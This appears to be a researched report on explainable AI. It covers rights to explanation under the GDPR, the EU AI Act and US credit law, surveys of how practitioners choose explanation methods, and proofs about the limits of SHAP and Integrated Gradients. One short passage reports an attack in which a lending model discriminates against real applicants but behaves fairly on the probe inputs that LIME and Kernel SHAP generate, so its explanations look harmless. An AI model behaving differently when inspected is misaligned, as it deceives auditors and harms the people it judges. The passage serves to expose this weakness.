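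The firm had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information if that would compromise one. The judges rejected that general rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. People can sometimes work out a company's rule even when it explains nothing. Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, mention the "5/24 rule" of the bank Chase, which turns away people who have opened five or more credit cards in the past 24 months. Applicants discovered it by comparing their results.

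### Which explanation would satisfy the Court

The Court of Justice gave one example of what might suffice for a credit profile: telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The loan applicant at (1,1), for example, could be told that she would have got the loan with a third less debt or half as many missed payments. But the judges said only that the Austrian court "could" find this sufficient, so they did not approve counterfactuals in general.

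The judgment does not discuss feature rankings. From scores of 2 for debt and 1 for missed payments, the applicant would learn which data counted, but not that missed payments add risk only for people with debt, which is arguably one of the principles the lender applied. A description of the procedure could include that in a sentence. Official guidelines on the GDPR, summarised in *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), also tend to favour describing the procedure. They suggest telling people which categories of data the organisation uses and why, how it builds the profile, and how it uses the profile to decide.

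A counterfactual may be more useful to someone who wants to apply again than to someone who wants to contest the refusal. Martens and colleagues imagined a bank that concealed discrimination even though it gave only true counterfactuals.

### Two duties in the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 13 sets out what the provider of a high-risk system owes the deployer. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk summary, *Article 13*, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to understand its output and use it appropriately, and must come with instructions that cover its purpose, capabilities, limitations, accuracy and robustness. In the version adopted in 2024, the instructions must also cover, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information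 relevant to explaining its output. That wording seems to allow a system with no such capabilities. Article 13 therefore calls for documentation, which goes to the deployer and not to the refused applicant.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions that the deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the explanation must be clear and meaningful and cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of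 the decision.

This right may reach people whom the GDPR right misses, because it does not require that software decide alone. It can apply, for example, when a loan officer relies on a score. It also requires information that attributions and counterfactuals do not contain. SHAP values for the score do not show whether the officer could have overridden it or whether she looked at anything else. However, EU or national law can restrict the right, and the right does not cover systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply, as Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded*.

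In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under product-safety laws. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, lists no exception for the chapter that contains Article 86, so Article 86 kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

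Article 86 already formally applies, but its practical effect is uncertain. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Union also exempted operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market when those rules begin, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Under a literal reading, someone refused a loan based on an old, unchanged system could have no claim under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

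### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires lenders to give applicants reasons for a refusal, whether or not they used AI. Chen and Storchan, who worked at JPMorgan, cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles customers to an explanation when a lender's action harms their access to credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets customers dispute incorrect data in their credit reports.

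As it stood in 2023, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, required lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Telling applicants that they had failed to reach a qualifying score was not enough. But the official commentary did not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice could say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

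A short feature ranking fits this duty well, and the commentary addressed the choice of baseline. A lender could compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. These baselines can give different reasons, and the reasons from the first also depend on who the people near the threshold are. Suppose that everyone who just passes the loan model scores exactly 2. If they have as much debt as the refused applicant but half the missed payments, the lender would cite missed payments in the notice. If they have as many missed payments but a third less debt, the lender would cite debt.

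The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in guidance from 2022 and 2023 that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too complex to explain. The bureau's leadership changed in 2025, so this guidance may no longer reflect its position.

### One refusal under four duties

The responses below are illustrations for the applicant at (1,1), and no court has approved their wording. The US row follows Regulation B as it stood in 2023.

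| Duty | Who owes whom | What the response might contain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation that makes the automated decision owes the applicant | "We used your debt and missed payments. Missed payments count for more when debt is higher. With a third less debt, or half the missed payments, you would have got the loan." |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The software provider owes the lender | Instructions on what the score is for, how accurate it is and when it is unreliable |
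| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender owes the applicant | "The system scored you 3, and our limit is 2. A loan officer reviewed the score and could have overruled it. The main factors were your debt and missed payments." |
| US credit law | The lender owes the applicant | "Principal reasons: level of debt; missed payments." |

### What researchers and campaigners want the laws to require

Many published accounts of these rights describe what their authors think the law ought to mean. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 contains no such requirement, although the Act's preamble describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme,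 Article 86 is likely to have limited practical impact beside the similar right in the GDPR.

State and colleagues argue that the GDPR requires enough information for a person to understand the reasons for a decision and its normative basis, meaning why the lender was entitled to make it. They think the duty should be just as demanding when the decision is favourable. The Court's ruling required an explanation of the procedure and principles, which may not be the same as a justification. Some theorists doubt that explanations of single predictions contain enough information to meet such duties, or that rankings of correlated features are stable enough to serve as reasons.

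### Legal experts judge explanations of a credit decision

State and colleagues also tested how legal experts would react to the explanations that software produces. They contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and received nine valid questionnaires, then held six interviews of about half an hour each. The participants acted as a bank's legal adviser. The bank's model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its predictions on German credit data were about 81.5% accurate. The explanations were meant for an ordinary customer whom the bank had refused.

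Every expert saw a global SHAP plot, which ranked the model's features by importance. Each also saw two of three local explanations:

- a SHAP plot for the individual customer (eight experts)
- a table of counterfactuals from a program called DiCE (six experts)
- a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome (four experts)

They judged each kind twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had wrongly classed as high-risk. Their answers hardly differed between the two.

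The global plot did worst, largely because it contained nothing about the customer. One expert also suspected that it gave the false impression that moving money from a savings account to a checking account would help. Some experts found the individual SHAP plots confusing and wanted plain text. The experts were evenly split on whether a customer could use one of these plots to contest the refusal. One thought that customers could contest a decision even without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to inquire further.

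A small majority of the experts thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, but most considered them unclear to an average consumer. One expert said the explanation seemed great for making a customer happy, since it told them how to improve their chances, but did not help assess discrimination. Opinions of the LORE rules ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the alternatives. Across the methods, the experts said the explanations lacked details about the individual case, plain language and reasons why the decision was lawful. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

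Only four to nine people judged each method, so the differences between methods mean little. The researchers recruited mostly academics from their own professional network, and they acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. The finding that the plots are hard to read is more convincing, because several participants struggled with them despite being specialists in the field. The study also began before the Court's ruling. The Court's example of a sufficient explanation resembles the counterfactuals, but a table that most of the experts thought an average consumer would not understand might well fail the Court's requirement that explanations be intelligible.

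### Whether a compliant explanation is faithful or useful

State and colleagues told their experts to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, but in CK's case the truthfulness of the explanation was in doubt. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so an unfaithful explanation breaches the GDPR, but the legal text offers no way to detect one. CK had grounds for suspicion because a good score did not fit with a refusal. Someone who received a false explanation that matched the outcome would probably never question it. An authority that obtained the formula could check the explanation, but Chen and Storchan note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate whether an explanation is correct.

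A legal right to an explanation does not establish that explanations help the people who receive them. The 2019 order in CK's favour was final, but in February 2025 the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

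## Surveys of how practitioners choose and check explanation methods

None of the laws on explanation names a method, so the people who build and study AI systems have to choose one. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked some of these people how they chose a method and checked the results. The team also used a language model to classify 617 research papers on explaining AI. They conclude that researchers should put less effort into new methods and more into deciding what explanations are for and how to test them.

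### How 34 people chose and checked their methods

Forty-three people answered the survey, each with a recent project in mind. Nine had used only interpretable models, and Moshkovitz and colleagues left them out of the main results because they had no post hoc method to choose or check. Twenty-four of the other 34 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 different techniques. Respondents could give more than one answer to each question.

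| Question | Answers from the 34 |
|---|---|
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented 52.9%; popular 47.1%; backed by rigorous research 29.4%; friendly interface for the end user 23.5% |
| How did you check that the explanations were correct? | Compared them with expert knowledge 44.1%; sanity checks 38.2%; a quantitative metric 35.3%; a user study 11.8%; no check, but they matched my expectations 14.7%; no check, and not sure 8.8% |
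| What was difficult? | Checking quality 44.1%; explaining the results to end users 44.1%; fitting the method into existing work 38.2%; computing resources or data 29.4%; choosing settings 26.5%; choosing a method 23.5% |
| Did it help you achieve your goals? | Significantly 44.1%; moderately 32.4%; slightly 14.7%; not at all 2.9%; not applicable 5.9% |

More respondents chose a method because it was easy to use or popular than because research supported it. Those reasons can be sensible, since good documentation prevents mistakes and a popular method's flaws are more likely to be known. But neither reason concerns what the recipient wants to know. The reported answers didn't include whether the method fitted the question, so we can't tell how many respondents considered this.

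Habit also seems to matter when methods disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of the same prediction to 25 researchers and data scientists. When Kernel SHAP disagreed with another method, participants chose Kernel SHAP about two-thirds of the time. Some preferred a method because its paper was more recent. Of the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

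In the 2026 survey, the most common check was comparing explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. For example, the explanation that revealed the "Posting" shortcut to Ribeiro and colleagues might have failed this check. Eight respondents (23.5%) did not check at all, and five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they had expected something similar.

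Moshkovitz and colleagues believe that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. The survey did not ask about this, but other studies give some reason to distrust the metrics. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which covers 3,735 instances of people working with AI, reports that common metrics did not match how well people made decisions. All nine researchers and practitioners interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026) described automated judges and metrics as an increasingly popular way to measure quality, but participants also found the scores hard to interpret and verify.

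About three-quarters of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped at least moderately. But in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 15 specialists in language processing said that their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Both results could be right, since a method can help and still fall short. Practitioners also can't easily know whether an explanation helped if they can't tell whether it was correct, and earlier research found that some data scientists were enthusiastic about tools whose output they misread.

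The sample was small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer. Even if the 34 respondents had been a random sample, the true share of people who don't know how to check the quality of explanations could be from about 29% to 61%. Most respondents (70.6%) worked in academia and only six in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about companies.

### What 617 papers claimed to do

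For the second study, Moshkovitz and colleagues searched paper abstracts from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the relevant papers and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each one's claims. The main text gives the years as 2023 and 2024, but the detailed results also include ICLR 2025.

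According to the model, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, only 11% claimed to include a user study.

The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers, chosen at random, by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). The true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. A 12% error rate would make little difference to the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it could matter a lot for rarer features. If the model wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, it would report user studies in 12% of papers even if none had one. The 25 checks were also spread over 20 questions, so each question was checked only about once.

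A separate count supports the view that user studies are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed that 128 of them (0.7%) included a study with people. They read only the papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", so they would have missed studies mentioned only in the body of a paper, and 0.7% is probably too low.

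Gemini also classed half of the 617 papers as mainly about models interpretable by design and a quarter as mainly about post hoc explanations. The percentages therefore cover more than the post hoc methods that Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise.

### Common mistakes in choosing

One mistake is to pick a method before stating the question. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg point out in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) that a counterfactual answers a clear question. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features are "important", but different attribution methods give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

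People also pick whatever explanation method is available. SHAP is a common choice. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of medical studies, found SHAP in 26 of the 56 studies that explained their models. A lender that already has SHAP installed may use it even when the applicant needs a counterfactual.

A third mistake is to leave the settings at their defaults. The survey had no direct question about this, but about a quarter of respondents found it unclear how to choose settings, and they may well keep the defaults. Researchers also use default settings. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does so to compare five methods fairly, with a baseline of zero for Integrated Gradients. Zero is also the default in the software library Captum, according to *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*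 (2024).

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the data is scaled. In the loan model, zero represents a person with no debt and no missed payments, and this baseline gave scores of 2 and 1. Suppose the average customer is at (0.5, 0.5), and an engineer shifts both features so that 0 means average, as engineers often do. With the same default baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients now compares the applicant with the average customer and gives scores of 1.25 and 0.75, even though the model's predictions haven't changed and nobody chose the new comparison.

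LIME's neighbourhood width also matters, and *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that no widely accepted rule exists for setting it. Other defaults may be harmless. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that using 2,000 background cases for SHAP instead of 500 did not significantly change how well the explanations matched the data. The settings that determine what question an explanation answers, such as the baseline, seem most important to check.

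### Matching the method to the question

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) includes a guide that matches common questions to explanation methods. The table below adapts that guide and adds a row on training examples, based on work by Koh and Liang. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the model's output for one person as a single feature varies.

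| Question | Method | What it does not establish | Example from the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this outcome? | Feature attribution | How the score would move if a feature changed | Debt gets 2, but clearing the debt lowers the score by 3 |
| What would change it? | Counterfactual explanation | Which features mattered most to the original outcome | Cutting debt by a third is enough, but missed payments also raised the score |
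| What if one feature were different? | ICE curve | How much that feature contributed to the current score | From 0 to 1, the curves for debt and missed payments rise by 3 and 2, which add up to more than the whole score |
| Which data caused it? | Influence of training examples | What removing several examples together would do | Dropping the loan with outcome 4 lowers the score by 0.33 and dropping one with outcome 3 changes nothing, but dropping both lowers it by 0.5 |
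| What does the model do overall? | Global feature importance, or a small decision tree that imitates the model | Why one person got a particular outcome | Missed payments matter overall, but not for someone with no debt |

People draw inferences from explanations that the explanations don't support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a credit decision. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine tried to rank features from ICE curves. Seeing an attribution, a counterfactual and ICE curves side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes, because participants tended to settle on one explanation and use it for everything. A team therefore can't avoid choosing between explanations by showing all of them.

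Liao and colleagues also propose a procedure for choosing:

1. Ask users what questions the system must answer, why they would ask them and what a good answer would look like.
2. Group similar questions and decide which matter most.
3. Have designers and engineers match those questions to methods.
4. Build a first version, test it against what users said they needed, and revise it.

They tried it with a team building a system to predict patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. One participant asked why a patient was at risk, which calls for a feature attribution method such as SHAP, but SHAP alone would not have answered most of her questions. She also asked whether she could adjust the patient's care, which calls for something closer to a counterfactual, and which groups of people were in the training data, which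 calls for documentation.

For "why" questions, the guide lists five techniques, including LIME and SHAP, and the team still has to choose among them and pick the settings. Liao and colleagues carried out the full procedure in one project and the first half in another. This shows that teams can follow the procedure, but not that it leads to better choices.

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, suggest filling in one card with the properties of each method and another with the stakeholder's needs, then writing down why the chosen method fits and where it falls short, which would be useful to an auditor later. They admit they have no general rule for matching the cards. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, propose having a language model choose the method from the user's question, but they have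 not yet tested whether it chooses well.

### A checklist for papers and the objections to it

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer five questions to ask of a paper on explanations:

- **Definition:** Does it state precisely what the explanation should achieve, and for whom?
- **Falsifiable claims:** Could some experiment prove its main claim wrong?
- **Faithfulness:** Does it test whether explanations match the model's behaviour, instead of only showing convincing pictures?
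- **Application:** Does it describe a concrete use, and not just say that explanations "help trust"?
- **Evaluation in context:** Does it test the method with people in the intended setting or, if that is impossible, with a substitute that others have validated?

They acknowledge that perhaps no single paper meets all five criteria, though researchers have met each one separately. Practitioners could ask the same questions before adopting a method. Many would have trouble with the question about application, since 58.8% of survey respondents gave enhancing trust as a goal.

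Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer several objections to their view that foundations should come first. One objection is that many existing methods are broken, so researchers should replace them instead of building theory around them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests, not theorems about existing methods. This seems right, because without a test nobody can tell which methods to replace.

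Another objection is that quick empirical work helps practitioners now, while building foundations may take years. The researchers answer that strong foundations would eventually produce larger and more lasting gains, but they give no example of this happening in the field. Their survey gives the objection some support, since most respondents said today's methods had helped them. The researchers don't want to halt work on new methods, so the disagreement is about how to divide effort. Neither of their studies measured what a given amount of effort achieves.

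The last objection is that theory can follow practice, as it did in deep learning, where researchers found methods that worked long before they understood why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, since anyone could see whether predictions improved, and that research on explanations has nothing comparable. This is their best argument, and it fits the finding that 44.1% of respondents did not know how to check quality. But it mainly supports developing better tests, because deep learning advanced through shared benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, without a formal definition of seeing. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves list an equivalent of ImageNet for explanations among the field's open problems.

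## Proofs about what feature scores reveal of a model

In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, nearly half of the practitioners found it hard to check the quality of their explanations, and most had used feature attribution. Part of this problem can be studied without an experiment, by working out mathematically how much a reader could learn about a model from perfectly computed feature scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can do no better than guessing when the reader wants to know how the model responds to changes near the input.

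### The same score for opposite behaviour

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness, as with Integrated Gradients earlier, means that the scores add up to the gap in output between the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ (or the average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs). Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs:

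$$\sum_i \phi_i(f)=f(x)-f(x'),\qquad \phi_i(af+bg)=a\,\phi_i(f)+b\,\phi_i(g)$$

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires the feature's score to be $f(x)-f(x')$. Take a baseline of $x'=0$ and an input of $x=1$. The function $x(1-x)$ is 0 at both points, so the score is 0. But its slope at 1 is −1, and raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers the output to −0.11, so a reader might wrongly conclude from the score that the feature makes no difference here. The function $x(1.5-x)$ has a score of +0.5, but it peaks at 0.75, and raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.44. A reader might wrongly take the positive score as a sign that more of the feature means a higher output.

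| Model | Score (baseline 0, input 1) | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| $x(1-x)$ | 0 | −1 |
| $x(1.5-x)$ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| $0.5x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\min(x,\,0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0 |

Three of these models have the same score, but near the input one falls, one rises and one is flat.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading feature scores as a hypothesis test. The reader sees the scores and must choose between two claims about the model near the input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". She may use any decision rule, including a random one. Her sensitivity is the probability that she answers "raises" when that is true, and her specificity is the probability that she answers "lowers" when that is true. Each is calculated for the model on which her rule does worst by that measure.

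Suppose she answers "raises" with probability $p$ whenever she sees a score of 0.5. She is then right with probability $p$ if the model is $0.5x$, and with probability $1-p$ if it is $x(1.5-x)$. Therefore

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

and she could reach a total of 1 by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

The general proof constructs such pairs by leaving a model unchanged in a small neighbourhood of the input and altering it elsewhere until the feature's score reaches the desired value. The class of possible models must be flexible enough to include the altered versions, which is easily true of neural networks. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood; otherwise the changes would not affect the score. The same argument applies to recourse and to checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature. In the table, neither a score of 0.5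 nor a score of 0 shows whether the model responds to the feature near the input.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so the theorem doesn't show that these properties conflict. It applies even when methods agree. With one feature and one baseline, all complete methods give the same score, and that score doesn't reveal the slope. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties, and conclude that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but the theorem isn't about disagreement.

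### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. Someone who wants to know whether raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output can compute both outputs and compare them. The ICE curves in the previous section are a series of such queries for one feature.

Guaranteeing how the model behaves across a whole neighbourhood takes more work, because it might behave differently between the points tested. The extra runs take almost no compute for a small loan model but could take a lot for a large one. They also require access to the model, so the lender can do them but the refused applicant can't.

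### When feature scores do work

Scores can reveal how a model behaves if the reader already knows the model is simple. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual Shapley value of feature $i$ in a linear model as $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ its value and $\mu_i$ its average. If an applicant's debt is 0.5 above average and has a score of 1.5, the weight must be 3, so cutting debt by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3.

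Additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, are almost as easy. A single score still doesn't give the slope, as $x(1.5-x)$ shows. But plotting a feature's scores for many people against its values traces out the feature's curve exactly.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to other kinds of explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of models that the reader considers possible and that give the observed prediction, then ask how far the explanation narrows that set. An explanation is "informative" if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit random labels than the original set. The standard measure of this ability is Rademacher complexity. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is faithful but uninformative, because it rules out none of these models.

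By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the reader knows the tree is shallow. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the exact slope at one point doesn't limit how the output changes slightly further away. It becomes informative if the reader knows the model's slopes and curvature are small.

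The standard is stricter than some readers need. Counterfactual explanations also fail it for differentiable functions in general. But if a refused loan applicant learns that cutting her debt by a third would be enough, and does exactly that, she will get the loan regardless of how the model behaves on other inputs, as long as nothing else about her or the model changes.

Interactions between features can also make SHAP values hard to interpret. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows a plot of SHAP values for a heart patient and the 50 most similar patients. The SHAP values for age rise with age, so a doctor would probably conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. But when the researchers varied only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell with age. The plot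 for age leaves out the effect that age can have on the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

They propose giving the doctor an "explanation card" with a band around the plot that shows the largest and smallest changes in prediction when age varies for any of these patients. This is another form of querying the model. The plot is a fair guide to the model near this patient if the band is narrow, but not if it is wide.

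The loan model shows why one number per feature may not be enough. Starting from (0,0), adding debt alone raises the output by 1, adding missed payments alone raises it by 0, and adding both raises it by 3. No two scores can match all three changes. If debt gets $a$ and missed payments get $b$, the total error $|1-a|+|b|+|3-a-b|$ is at least 2, and the Shapley values of 2 and 1 reach that minimum. Adding a separate score for the pair allows an exact match, with 1 for debt, 0 for missed payments and 2 for having both.

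*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar lower bound for sums of two overlapping products. It also proves that, for any polynomial, one score per term is enough to remove the error. In the paper's calculations, the smallest possible error grows exponentially with the number of features, but that error is a total over all combinations of features, whose number also grows exponentially. Scoring groups also has a drawback, because a model with hundreds of terms might need hundreds of scores.

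### What it means for a feature to be absent

Shapley values also depend on how the software fills in absent features. The interventional version, which many papers call marginal, ignores the known features when it does this, while the conditional version takes them into account.

Suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with even odds. The model is $f=x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. For a person at (1,1), the average outputs are:

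| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2=1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. In the marginal version, learning $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ at its average of 0.5. In the conditional version, $x_2=1$ means $x_1$ must be 1 too.

In the marginal version, $x_1$ therefore adds 0.5 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are 0.25 and 0.25. Both pairs sum to 0.5, the gap between this person and the average.

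To calculate the 0.5 in the third row, the marginal version has to run the model at (0,1), a kind of person who doesn't exist. This is harmless for $f=x_1$, but the model $11x_1-10x_2$ gives the same output as $x_1$ for every real person and has marginal scores of 5.5 and −5. The scores differ only because the two models give different outputs for people who don't exist, and no amount of real data could show which model is better.

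Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that uses this weakness. The attacker trains a model that discriminates against real applicants but gives unbiased outputs on the strange inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP generate, so that the explanations look harmless.

The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but for the same reason it gives the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $11x_1-10x_2$ the same scores, 0.25 and 0.25. It also requires the joint distribution of the features, which is typically unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. The software therefore has to estimate the distribution, and the estimate may be wrong.

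### True to the model or true to the data

People who favour the marginal version think a feature the model doesn't use should score zero. They also point out that the marginal version corresponds to an intervention, in which someone sets a feature to a value and leaves the others alone. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) attributes this argument to Janzing and colleagues and adds that the most common software uses the marginal version.

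Chen and colleagues trained a linear model that used people's age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether they would die within five years. The model had no access to body mass index. The marginal score for body mass index was zero, but its conditional score was not, because it is correlated with features that the model did use.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the question being asked. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement the "indirect influence" debate. If a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcodes, a score for ethnicity could reveal that the model still treats ethnic groups differently. Chen and colleagues mention this use but note that one could also look for such proxies by checking correlations directly.

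They argue that neither version is better in general and the choice depends on whether the scores should be true to the model or true to the data. They ran a test for each purpose. In the first, meant to represent explaining a model, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a lending platform. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

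This result was almost inevitable. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, which the test measured. The test confirms that marginal scores describe the model, but it doesn't show that they help applicants, who can't set one feature to its average while keeping everything related to it the same.

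The other test used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. The researchers chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer that ranking. But she could instead train an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes. Chen and colleagues found that with this model, even marginal scores spread credit among those genes.

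The dispute has continued. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that running the model on unrealistic inputs is a "genuine cost" when the question is which features carry information about the prediction. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the score into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* found a third version clearest, even though it draws each absent feature separately and so produces more impossible inputs.

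"True to the data" is also a somewhat generous name for the conditional version. Suppose someone weighs people in their clothes, weighs the clothes separately, and subtracts to get body weight. The weight of the clothes may be unrelated to body weight, but the calculation needs it, so it gets a score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that both versions give non-zero scores to such variables, called suppressors, which have no statistical link to what the model predicts. A biologist who read such a score as evidence of a link would be wrong.

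The marginal version seems better for a refused loan applicant or an auditor who wants to know what the lender's model does, as long as somebody checks how many unrealistic inputs it relies on. Sarpong and Commey also recommend it as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of the conditional version when features are closely related.

### A reporting checklist

A reader who sees only "0.5 and 0" can't tell which of these choices produced the numbers. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose that every study using attributions report ten items. The right-hand column shows their list applied to the loan model's scores of 2 and 1.

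| Item | What to report | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output that the scores explain | $x_1+2x_1x_2$; the risk score at (1,1), not the yes-or-no decision |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any rescaling of the scores | Debt and missed payments; scores not rescaled |
| 3 | The baseline | (0,0) |
| 4 | What absence means | Absent features take the baseline's values |
| 5 | The path, or the orders sampled | Both possible orders |
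| 6 | Which mathematical properties hold | Complete and linear, among others |
| 7 | Approximation error and random seeds | None, since the calculation is exact |
| 8 | Whether the scores depend on what the model learned | Changing the 2 in the formula to 0 changes the scores to 1 and 0 |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Clearing the debt lowers the output by 3, not 2; at (1, 0.99) the scores are 1.99 and 0.99 |
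| 10 | Known problems that may apply | Few real people have many missed payments and no debt |

They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Items 3 and 4 would remove the ambiguity between 0.5 and 0.25 with little extra work for the researcher. The list helps less with the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues found. A study could report the baseline, the properties and the exact calculation for $x(1.5-x)$, and a reader would still take +0.5 to mean that the output rises with $x$. Only item 9 might prevent this mistake, if the researcher chose a measure that compares the scores with actual changes in output near the input.

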